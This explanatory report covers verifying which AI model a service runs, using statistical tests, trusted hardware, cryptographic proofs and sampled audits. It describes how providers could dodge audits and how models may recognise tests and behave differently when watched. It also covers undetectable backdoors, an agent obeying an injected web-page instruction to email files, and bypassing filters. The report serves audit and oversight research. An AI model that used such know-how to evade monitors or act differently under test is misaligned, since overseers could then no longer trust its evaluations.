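| Substitute | Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit version | Rank-based | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| | Model equality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit version | Rank-based | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
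| | Model equality | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Neither test can reliably detect 8-bit compression with this number of replies. The rank-based test does much better with changes meant to alter behaviour. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 on hidden prompts with instructions for the model to ignore its safety training, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass over the data. An auditor concerned mainly with such changes can learn a good deal without the provider's help.

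A positive result still doesn't show what caused it. On one live service, the equality test flagged Mistral 7B in every trial because the service dropped a space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the share of trials flagged fell to 21%. They have not tested their own method against a provider that knows how it works.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Recent Nvidia graphics processors offer one that works with a similar environment on the main processor.

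When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, including the operating system's core and start-up settings, to produce a measurement. The auditor sends a nonce, and the processor signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the nonce and the measurement. A certificate links the signing key to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, builds the same software from its published source code, and confirms that the measurement of this build matches the one in the report. The graphics processor needs its own attestation because it runs the model.

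The weights are too large to load and hash at start-up, so the provider can put them on a read-only disk image with a Merkle tree over its blocks. The start-up settings contain the root of the tree, so the measurement covers the root. The operating system checks each block of weights against the root whenever the software reads it, and rejects a block that doesn't match. An auditor of an open model can build the image from the public checkpoint and compute the root.

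The auditor also has to know that the replies it receives come from the attested machine, because the provider could otherwise attest one machine and answer from another. The software can create a key pair inside the environment and have the processor include the public key in the attestation. If a reply is signed with the private key, it came from that software.

This approach covers the floating-point model that customers use, and it adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% and made the first token take 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%.

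In exchange, the auditor has to trust the makers of both processors to keep their certificate keys safe and to design chips that don't leak secrets. The chips' physical protection is equally important, because the provider being audited controls the building they are in. A provider that extracted the signing key from one genuine chip could sign an attestation for software it never ran. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is correct. For example, a valid measurement would have included the chat-template fault that broke Kimi K2's tool calls.

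### What a proof adds when the weights are open

| Check | Who needs the weights | What the auditor relies on | Cost | What can go undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-based text test | Provider and auditor | Its own copy of the model | 100 API replies and 10,000 short local ones | 8-bit compression, occasional substitution |
| Activation fingerprint | Provider and auditor | Its own rerun | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass | Text that another model wrote |
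| Same-seed comparison | Provider and auditor | Its own rerun and a seed the provider didn't choose | One pass | Choices between nearly tied tokens |
| Random path | Provider | The weight commitment and a challenge sent after the run | Milliseconds for the provider | Changes to a few values |
| Attestation | Provider | Chip makers, physical security and the published software | About 3% of throughput on a busy server | Software bugs, a stolen signing key |
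| Exact proof (Sable) | Provider | The cryptography and the verifier program | About 40 to 50 times inference | Anything outside the statement |

An auditor with the weights and a suitable processor rarely needs a proof to satisfy itself. A same-seed comparison requires one pass of the model, works with the provider's normal engine, and would expose most substitutions within a few hundred tokens.

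Without a proof, it is harder for the auditor to convince someone else. A regulator has to trust that the auditor ran the comparison properly or repeat it on a graphics processor. With a proof, the regulator needs only the proof file and the published commitment and circuit digest, not the weights. Checking a 4,096-token Sable proof takes about 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary computer, and the check gives the same result years later.

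The other checks that don't require the regulator to rerun the inference become less reliable over time. A record of random paths is convincing only if the regulator believes the challenge came after the commitment, since a provider that knew the path could have prepared for it. A signed attestation can also be checked later, but if someone extracts the chip's key, the regulator can no longer tell a genuine old report from a forged one.

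## From single proofs to an audit of a service

A valid proof covers one exchange, but the auditor wants to make a claim about a service that may answer a million requests a day. Proving every reply would take an enormous amount of computation. Proving a random sample takes far less, and it works as long as the provider can't influence which exchanges are sampled.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe an audit in which the auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for proofs only after the replies have arrived. With an open-weight model and Sable's exact proofs, such an audit could run as follows:

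1. A registry publishes the weight commitment and circuit digest, and the auditor recomputes both from the reference checkpoint.
2. The auditor runs its tests of behaviour on the committed integer model.
3. The provider serves that integer model to every customer. The customer's software picks a nonce for each request, and the provider signs the prompt, reply, nonce and decoding policy.
4. At the end of the month, the auditor draws a random sample of the signed exchanges.
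5. The provider has a week to produce a proof for each exchange in the sample.
6. The auditor counts the proofs that are valid, the proofs that fail and the proofs that never arrive.

The signatures settle disputes about what the provider sent. Without them, a hostile customer could edit a reply and blame the provider, and a provider caught cheating could claim that the customer had edited it.

Proving a reply some time after sending it does no harm. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) call this approach "predict, then prove" in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. With Sable, the provider needs to store only the text of each exchange and a few settings, because rerunning the integer model reproduces the intermediate values. At four bytes per token, a million exchanges of 4,096 tokens take up about 16 GB.

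### How many exchanges to check

If a share α of the replies came from another model, n random checks all miss them with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability at 5% or less, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α),

which is roughly 3/α. For α = 1% the answer is 299. The costs in this table assume that every exchange has 4,096 tokens, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof.

| Share of replies from another model | Checks to find one with 95% probability | With 99% probability | Proving cost at 95% |
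| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | $1.86 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $19 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $192 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | $1,917 |

As Guo and colleagues point out, the number of checks does not depend on how many requests the service handles. But if all 299 proofs are valid, the auditor can rule out only substitution rates of 1% or more, with 95% confidence. A provider handling a million requests a day could still have sent almost 10,000 replies daily from another model.

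A sample of all traffic also gives little information about small groups of customers. If one hospital accounts for 0.1% of requests, a sample of 299 has a 74% chance of containing none of its exchanges. An auditor who cares about medical advice should draw a separate sample of 299 from the medical exchanges.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a reply from the wrong model. If it does so only with probability q, the auditor must replace α with αq. FlashProve's default policy checks one token, so if the substitute produces a different token 30% of the time, finding a 1% substitution takes 998 checks instead of 299. Guo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a check never raises a false alarm but detects only 1% of bad replies. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 checks are still enough.

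### How a provider could defeat the sample

The calculation fails if the provider can recognise all of the auditor's requests and use the right model only for those. Partial recognition also helps the provider. If it cheats on 1% of ordinary requests but recognises 90% of the auditor's requests, only 0.1% of the auditor's replies come from the wrong model, and the auditor needs 2,995 checks.

A provider could recognise an auditor by an account name or a well-known benchmark question. It could also recognise an auditor by the nonce that Sable requires if only auditors send one, so every customer's software should send one too. The safest approach is to sample ordinary customers' exchanges, since the provider then has no separate group of requests to recognise. This raises a privacy problem, because whoever verifies a Sable proof has to see the whole prompt and reply. Customers could verify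 their own proofs and report only the results, but the auditor would then have to trust those reports.

The provider must also commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor has chosen. Otherwise, it could use the right model for only those replies. The signature on each exchange prevents the provider from replacing a reply later.

The draw has to be unpredictable. A provider that cheated on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of escaping any one draw of 299. If the auditor derived the draw from a hash of the provider's own log of exchanges, the provider could change an unimportant entry and recompute the hash until it got a favourable draw, which would take about 20 attempts. The auditor should therefore supply fresh randomness after the provider has published a commitment to the log. Customers can check that the log includes their exchanges, so the provider can't safely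 leave out the ones it cheated on.

Finally, the provider must not be able to choose which replies it proves. If 1% of replies are substituted, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them. A provider could blame technical faults for the three missing proofs, and it would escape detection if the auditor drew replacements. The auditor should therefore count a missing proof as a failure unless there is good evidence of an innocent cause. Allowing one unexplained failure raises the required sample from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

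For an open-weight model, the auditor can settle most of these cases by rerunning the integer model on the signed exchange. If the tokens match, the reply was genuine and only the proof is missing.

Proofs that a provider volunteers are weak evidence about the rest of the service. Even 10,000 valid proofs do not put an upper bound on the substitution rate if the provider picked the exchanges. Proofs that customers request only for suspicious replies tend to overstate that rate. South and colleagues suggest such challenges as an alternative that takes less computation than proving everything, and they are a good way to catch a fault. But if five of 50 suspicious replies fail, the auditor can't conclude that 10% of the service's replies are bad.

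### Sampling replies from an ordinary engine

An exact proof would reject most honest replies from a floating-point engine, so Guo and colleagues compare logits instead. The provider commits to the logits behind each token as it generates a reply. If the auditor selects that reply, the provider runs a full-precision version of the model on the same tokens and proves how far apart the two sets of logits are. Both runs use the same tokens so that a single changed token can't make them diverge.

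One possible measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the engine gave two tokens 60% and 40%, and the full-precision model gives them 58% and 42%, the distance is 0.02. A single distance proves little, but across many replies, a different model makes the distances larger overall, while coarser quantization spreads them more widely.

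The method also covers overbilling for hidden reasoning tokens, which leaves no trace in the text. Many providers charge for these tokens, and a customer can't tell whether the model wrote 600 of them or the 1,000 on the bill. To justify the extra 400, the provider would have to invent generation steps, and the logits for those steps would not match.

In a prototype built on vLLM, the audit reduced throughput by about 1%. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. They exclude a provider that would use extra computation to pass off another model's replies as the advertised model's. This exclusion is reasonable for a billing dispute but less so for an audit of behaviour, since someone who wanted to change the answers to a few political questions might be willing to pay for the extra computation.

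### What an audit costs

A Sable audit of 299 exchanges costs about $19 if each exchange has 4,096 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, Solberg puts each proof at 28 cents, so the audit costs about $84. The shorter proofs would take 7.7 hours to generate on one graphics processor, fill 39 GiB, and take about an hour and a half to verify on one core.

The lower price of 4.4 cents, for proofs that cover four texts each, is usually unavailable here because a batch requires texts of equal length, and random exchanges rarely meet that requirement. Even replies of equal length can't be combined into a batch afterwards if the provider sampled each from its own seed, because Solberg derives a batch's seed from all of its prompts together.

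Proving all traffic is different. This table compares the two for a service that handles a million 4,096-token exchanges a day, each with a 512-token reply, and serves 32 customers at a time on each processor.

| | Proving 299 exchanges a month | Proving every exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving cost per month | $19 | $1.9 million |
| Processors for proving | One, for 7.7 hours | About 1,070, all the time |
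| Proofs to store per month | 39 GiB | About 3,800 TiB |

Serving the same traffic with Sable's engine takes about 27 processors. The monthly audit therefore adds about 0.04% to the provider's computation, while proving everything would multiply it by about 40.

The provider's main expense is serving the integer model. An ordinary FP8 engine could handle the same traffic with about 15 processors, so the switch adds roughly $20,000 a month, a thousand times the cost of the proofs. A provider that objects to the cost of the audit is more likely to object to changing its engine than to producing the proofs.

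The auditor could also skip the proofs and rerun all 299 exchanges. Sable's engine processes a 4,096-token text in about 1.3 seconds, so this would take six or seven minutes and cost less than 30 cents. The proofs cost $19 more but provide evidence that other people can check.

### Proving a benchmark score

So far the auditor has run the tests, and other people have to trust the results. South and colleagues showed in 2024 how a provider can prove the results. The provider publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a set of test questions, and proves each answer against that hash. Anyone can then check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and calculate the score. If a customer's reply later has a proof with the same hash, the customer knows that it came from the model with that score.

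The demonstrations used small models. One classified handwritten digits, and the proofs for the entire test set took up less than 100 MB. Another was nanoGPT, a GPT-2-style language model, which ran on a sample of programming problems. Each token needed a separate proof, but the provider could compute these in parallel because ordinary inference had already produced the text.

Sable makes such a proof affordable for a much larger model. In Solberg's tests, MMLU prompts averaged about 700 tokens, so all 14,042 questions total about 9.8 million tokens. At Sable's price per token for a 4,096-token text, proving the full set would cost about $150. The actual cost would depend on how well questions of different lengths fit into shared proofs.

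Anyone with the hardware can rerun the benchmark on an open-weight model, so a proved score is more useful for a private fine-tuned version, which outsiders can't run. Its owner would need a proof system that hides the weights, such as FlashProve.

The provider can publish the individual proofs or only a proof of the final score. The individual proofs let others calculate results that the provider did not report. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose high overall accuracy hides much better performance on white and male faces. A proof of the score alone keeps the answers private, but others cannot look for such differences. Someone also has to check the scoring program, which is easy when it compares digits but harder when it classifies paragraphs as refusals.

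Choosing the questions still takes judgement, and a provider can exploit this without proving anything false. It could run 20 benchmarks and publish the three best scores. It could also fine-tune the model on a public test set before committing to the weights, then prove the high score. An auditor can prevent this kind of preparation by choosing new questions after the provider publishes the commitment. South and colleagues allow for this, since the questions can come from red teaming, in which testers look for new ways to make a model misbehave. Someone still has to decide whether 500 questions about chemical weapons cover the dangers that matter, and what score is good enough.

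### What Anthropic's proposed uses would require

Infobae reports that Anthropic named four uses for FlashProve when it released the tool. Independent evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested. Customers could detect a compromised server. A company could prove that a particular model had carried out a security analysis, and regulators could require companies to serve only approved models.

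The evaluators' case is closest to the audit described here. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) notes that evaluators test models both before and after release. For a closed model, the company would have to publish its commitment before testing began and prove to the evaluator that its replies came from the committed model, so that it couldn't supply a safer model for the tests than the one it released. After release, the evaluator would check a random sample of customers' exchanges against the same commitment. Whenever the company changed the weights, the evaluator would have to decide which tests to repeat.

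Random sampling is a poor defence against a compromised server. If an intruder altered 200 replies to one customer, out of 30 million sent by the service that month, a random sample of 299 would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. To protect itself, the customer would need to verify a proof of every reply before acting on it. With Sable, this means waiting a minute and a half and paying 6.4 cents for each 4,096-token exchange, which is acceptable for approving a large payment but not for a chat. The customer also has to get the commitment from somewhere other than the server, since an intruder there could replace the commitment too.

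To prove that a security review took place, a company would show that a named model had received its code and replied that it found no serious flaws. Enter.co's *FlashProve* describes the aim as showing that a leading cybersecurity model, not a degraded one, did the review. The reader would have to confirm that the code in the prompt matched the code in the product, and that the instructions asked for a thorough review. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 100 lines of code, is also far too short. The company could also ask for the review 20 times with different wording and present only the most favourable reply. To rule this out, the customer who wants the assurance could write the instructions and choose the nonce. The same weakness applies to another use that Infobae mentions, certifying that an AI system has endorsed a company's business plan.

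A regulator could publish a list of approved commitments and demand proofs for a random sample of a company's replies. According to Enter.co, the regulator would not need to see the weights or the hardware. But it would need a complete record of the traffic, because a company could otherwise leave an unapproved service out of the log. Inspectors posing as customers could check public services for exchanges missing from the log, but they could not do this for a model that the company used only internally.

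Anthropic also expects such proofs to help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities*, 2026). Such requirements would limit how fast companies develop AI. Infobae's example is a commitment to devote a certain amount of computing capacity to a purpose. A proof of inference shows that a particular model could produce a particular reply, but not what the company's other processors were doing. A regulator would also need an inventory of those processors and a way to account for their time, including any time spent on training.

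None of these uses has reached customers through FlashProve. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, Anthropic has not announced plans to deploy it in its own or other companies' products. Solberg's measurements for Sable come from tests on a single processor, and Guo and colleagues describe a prototype. The INTELLECT-2 training project has used activation fingerprints in practice, but its organisers were checking computers that worked for them. An outside auditor needs the provider to sign its replies, serve a provable model and produce proofs on demand, and a provider has little reason to do this unless customers or a regulator insist.

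## What a valid proof says about behaviour, and what it does not

Suppose an audit goes perfectly. The auditor draws 299 customers' exchanges at random, and the provider produces a valid proof for each. The auditor now wants to draw a conclusion about how the service behaves, and the argument has several steps:

1. The auditor tested the integer model with weight commitment C.
2. In the tests, the model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests.
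3. The same integer model wrote the replies that customers received.
4. Customers' dangerous requests reach the model in much the same form as the test requests did.
5. The service therefore refuses about 99% of dangerous requests.

A proof establishes step 3 for one reply, and the random sample extends it to at least 99% of replies with 95% confidence. Steps 1 and 2 depend on the auditor's own records. The proof does not support step 4, and most of the ways the argument can fail involve that step.

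The integer model's reply depends only on the tokens it receives, the decoding policy and the seed. A customer who sends one of the test prompts under greedy decoding therefore gets exactly the same reply as in the test. For every other prompt, the auditor is generalising from the test prompts, which works only if they resemble what customers send. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in reply to 0.1% of dangerous requests in English and 5% of those in Swahili. If 95% of the test requests are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the measured rate is about 0.35%. A service that receives equal numbers in the two languages has a rate of about 2.6%, even though the weights are the same and every proof is valid.

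Behaviour can also depend on numerical precision, as the change in Qwen3-32B's answer style showed, which is why step 1 specifies the integer model.

### Attributing a harmful reply

A newspaper might publish a chatbot's instructions for making a poison. The company running the service could say the newspaper invented them, and the model's developer could blame the company's server. Readers would have only a screenshot as evidence.

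A valid Sable proof would show that the harmful text is the committed model's own output, so there would be no need to suspect tampering or a substitute model. The developer can reproduce the reply on its own copy, then run the floating-point release to see whether the conversion contributed.

The proof does not show that the company served the reply. With open weights and open-source software, the newspaper could have run the model and made the proof itself. To show who sent the reply, the newspaper also needs the company's signature on the exchange.

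FlashProve's default policy and Song's proposal leave more doubt, because the poison recipe could be in the part of the reply that the proof does not check.

Even an exact proof doesn't establish who is to blame. If a prompt contains a harmful recipe and asks the model to repeat it, the proof will still be valid. Readers can see that this happened because the proven statement includes the whole prompt.

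A single proved reply is also poor evidence of how often the model behaves that way. A customer with the open weights knows everything that determines Sable's seed, so they can try nonces locally until one gives a harmful reply. They then send only that nonce to the provider, which returns the harmful reply on what looks like a first attempt. If the model gives such a reply once in 10,000 samples, the search takes about 10,000 local runs on average.

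One remedy is for the provider to commit to its own random value before it sees the customer's nonce, and for the seed to depend on both. Neither side could then search for a reply that suits it, although the provider could still refuse to answer.

### The same weights with different instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change had bypassed its review process and that it would publish Grok's system prompts.

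If that account is right, the weights did not change, so a weight commitment would have been the same before and after. Tests of the model from the week before would still have been accurate for those weights, but they would have been a poor guide to what users read that day.

Anyone who checked a reply's Sable proof would have seen the new instructions, while with a committed system prompt they would have seen only a new identifier. Publishing the prompt helps readers only if they know the service uses the published version, which a proof can establish for each reply it covers.

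Much smaller changes can also affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on harmful requests from HarmBench, with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one 7-billion-parameter model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect, but an auditor can't know in advance which combinations matter.

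The auditor should therefore run the tests with the service's actual system prompt and repeat them when the prompt changes. This is manageable for a chatbot with one prompt. But a provider that sells API access may have thousands of business customers, each with its own instructions, and the auditor can test only some of them.

### Filters, tools and agent software

Many services screen text with classifiers, separate models that label it as safe or unsafe. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected tests of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model, and the service either refused a flagged prompt or fell back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

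With proofs, the evaluators could have determined which model had answered, because the provider could not have proved Opus 4.8's replies against Fable 5's commitment. They would still have needed other evidence to determine whether the classifiers flagged the right prompts.

An auditor that tests open weights on its own machine leaves out the provider's filter, so its tests can make the service look more dangerous than it is. If the model gives dangerous help in 1% of tests and the filter blocks 90% of those replies, customers get it 0.1% of the time. To measure that rate, the auditor has to test the service with the filter in place.

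Agent software carries out the model's tool calls and feeds the results back in the next prompt. If the model writes a call to delete one temporary file, a proof covers the tokens of that call, but it does not show whether the software asked the customer for permission, deleted the right file or deleted the whole folder.

A valid proof also does not establish that a tool returned the text recorded as its result. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to email the customer's files to a stranger, and it does so. A proof of that exchange shows the page's text in the prompt and the email call in the reply, so an investigator can see that the model followed the instruction. But the proof would look the same if the agent software had inserted the instruction and falsely attributed it to the page. To rule that out, the investigator needs an independent record of the page's contents.

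An agent that calls the model 30 times during a long task, with 4,096 tokens per call, needs 30 proofs, which would cost about $1.90 in total at Solberg's estimate. That is affordable for an investigation, but the proofs would cover only the model's part of the task.

### Inputs that no test reaches

If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a service that answers a million requests a day will receive about one a day. An auditor who finds no failures in 10,000 random prompts can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but not that it is zero.

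That calculation assumes that failures occur by chance. Someone who trains a model can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave badly on inputs that only they know how to produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

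"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor activated with a secret key to any classifier. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing lets someone who can only send inputs to the original and altered classifiers find even one input on which they differ. For two simple kinds of model, the paper also proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

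The theorem rules out any general argument that a model is free of backdoors because it has passed enough tests. It does not prove that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who studies its weights, because the theorem concerns classifiers and an auditor of open weights can do more than send inputs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor in a language model only through the labels of the training examples, by marking which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If training on 5,000 such examples teaches the model the attacker's rule, then a defender with 5,000 labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that has also learned it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion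 parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

An auditor can't rely on this result alone. The defender needs examples of triggering inputs, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem. The result also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the randomness in training, as a dishonest developer could.

Verifiable inference doesn't find backdoors, because a reply to a trigger is a correct output of the committed weights and so gets a valid proof. It does stop the provider from adding a backdoor to the weights after the tests. If somebody uses a trigger on the service and a customer notices the odd reply, the signed exchange contains the trigger, and the auditor can study it on its own copy of the model.

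### Models that recognise a test

The integer model receives only tokens, so an account name or internet address can't reveal to it that an auditor is testing it unless the software writes these into the prompt. The text of the prompt can still reveal the test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, then asked each model which kind it was reading. They measured performance by AUROC, the share of test–use pairs in which the model gives the test transcript the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-weight developer did best. The four open-weight models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

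These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The researchers did not measure whether noticing a test changes how the models behave.

Smaller open-weight models seem to rely heavily on a prompt's format to tell tests from real requests. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of these models, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. In a second set of prompts, some real requests were written like benchmark questions and some test questions were written like casual chat. The best score on that set was 0.622, and two models that had done well on the first set fell to about 0.5. For such models, an auditor can remove much of the clue by writing tests in the style of ordinary requests.

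Reading a model's replies is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. In each, a simple measurement of the activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would contain one. Frequent mentions of tests can also spoil an audit. The paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

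The harm depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it classifies a request as a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of cases when it classifies a request as real, and in 0.2% when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests but misclassifies 20% of real requests as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.56%, while the rate for customers will be 1.64%.

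It is less clear whether real models behave like this. In the HarmBench experiment, telling models that a grader would assess the reply reduced compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real reduced it slightly more, to 12.2%. The experiment therefore shows that framing affects compliance, but not that models behave better in tests. In another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, one model flatly refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. Its compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because most of the refusals it dropped became ambiguous answers.

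With open weights, the auditor can also alter the internal signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Because this experiment runs on a modified model, its results are evidence about how the model works, not direct measurements of the committed model.

The auditor can avoid the problem by reading replies that customers have already received. Nobody wrote the requests behind those replies as tests, and the proofs show that the committed model produced the replies. If none of 299 random exchanges contains a harmful reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all replies are harmful. But dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the auditor would have to search about 300,000 exchanges to collect 300 of them, and customers may object to that.

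### Why identity is still worth proving

None of the five fields in a Sable statement covers whether the reply is true or safe. The proof is equally valid whether the reply recommends the correct dose of a medicine or ten times that dose. Ticong likewise writes of FlashProve that a business still needs separate evaluations of accuracy, safety and suitability for the task after a successful identity check. A provider that labels each reply "verified" would therefore mislead many customers.

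Proving identity is still useful despite these exceptions. Without it, the month of tests is evidence only about the auditor's own machine, because the service might be running another model. This holds even if every other step of the argument is sound, with realistic requests, the right system prompt and careful grading.

An auditor who tests the service directly still needs to verify the model's identity. The results describe whatever model answered during the test, and to apply them to later customers, the auditor has to know that the same model is still answering.

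Proving which model is being served also lets many companies share one set of tests. If the 23 companies that hosted DeepSeek's model in late 2025 could all show that they served the same committed version, they could all rely on the same month of tests, and an auditor would only need to check what each host had added, such as its system prompt and filters. Without that proof, someone would have to run the full month of tests separately for each host.

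### Proving the behaviour itself

A provider could in principle prove claims about a model's behaviour as well as its identity. For language models, this is practical when the claim concerns a fixed list of prompts. South and colleagues demonstrated benchmark proofs of this kind, which would work equally well for a statement such as "the model refused 990 of these 1,000 requests". Such a proof would not show how the model responds to requests outside the list.

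To count the refusals, the provider could grade the replies with a second model, commit to that model's weights, and prove its judgements too. The same approach could cover a safety filter. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next but suggests giving them separate commitments. If proving time were proportional to parameter count, a 3-billion-parameter classifier would add about nine seconds to Sable's 92.5-second proof. The customer would then know that the reply had passed the filter, but not whether the filter had classified it correctly.

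A claim about every possible prompt is far harder to prove. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁰³ prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used knowledge of how very small transformers work inside to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs without checking each one. They had trained these models to pick the largest of a few numbers. One obstacle they identified is that small errors with no clear pattern build up, and a model with billions of parameters has many more places for such errors.

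Some guarantees about a safety filter are easier to obtain. Erase-and-check, a method published by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, protects a filter against attackers who add tokens to the end of a harmful request. In one version, the filter checks the prompt as received, then with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. The service blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts. If the filter flags the harmful request on its own, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't get it through. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise on their own.

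Backdoors limit what anyone can establish by examining a finished model. Suppose a training method produced robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input could alter their answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they could produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one. A small change to any input would still alter its answer. Any efficient test that approved every robust classifier would therefore also approve some backdoored ones.

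A developer might instead prove how it trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a possible defence, provided the verifier supplies the random numbers used in training or can confirm that they were random. Such a proof would help a client who specifies the data and the program and pays only for computing power, but it would help much less when the developer chooses both, as the developers of open-weight models do.

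Qwen2.5's developers trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. At Sable's rate of 44 tokens per second, proving only the forward passes of training for the 32-billion-parameter model would take one processor about 13,000 years and cost roughly $280 million at $2.50 an hour. Training also computes how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward passes, and Sable cannot prove that part.
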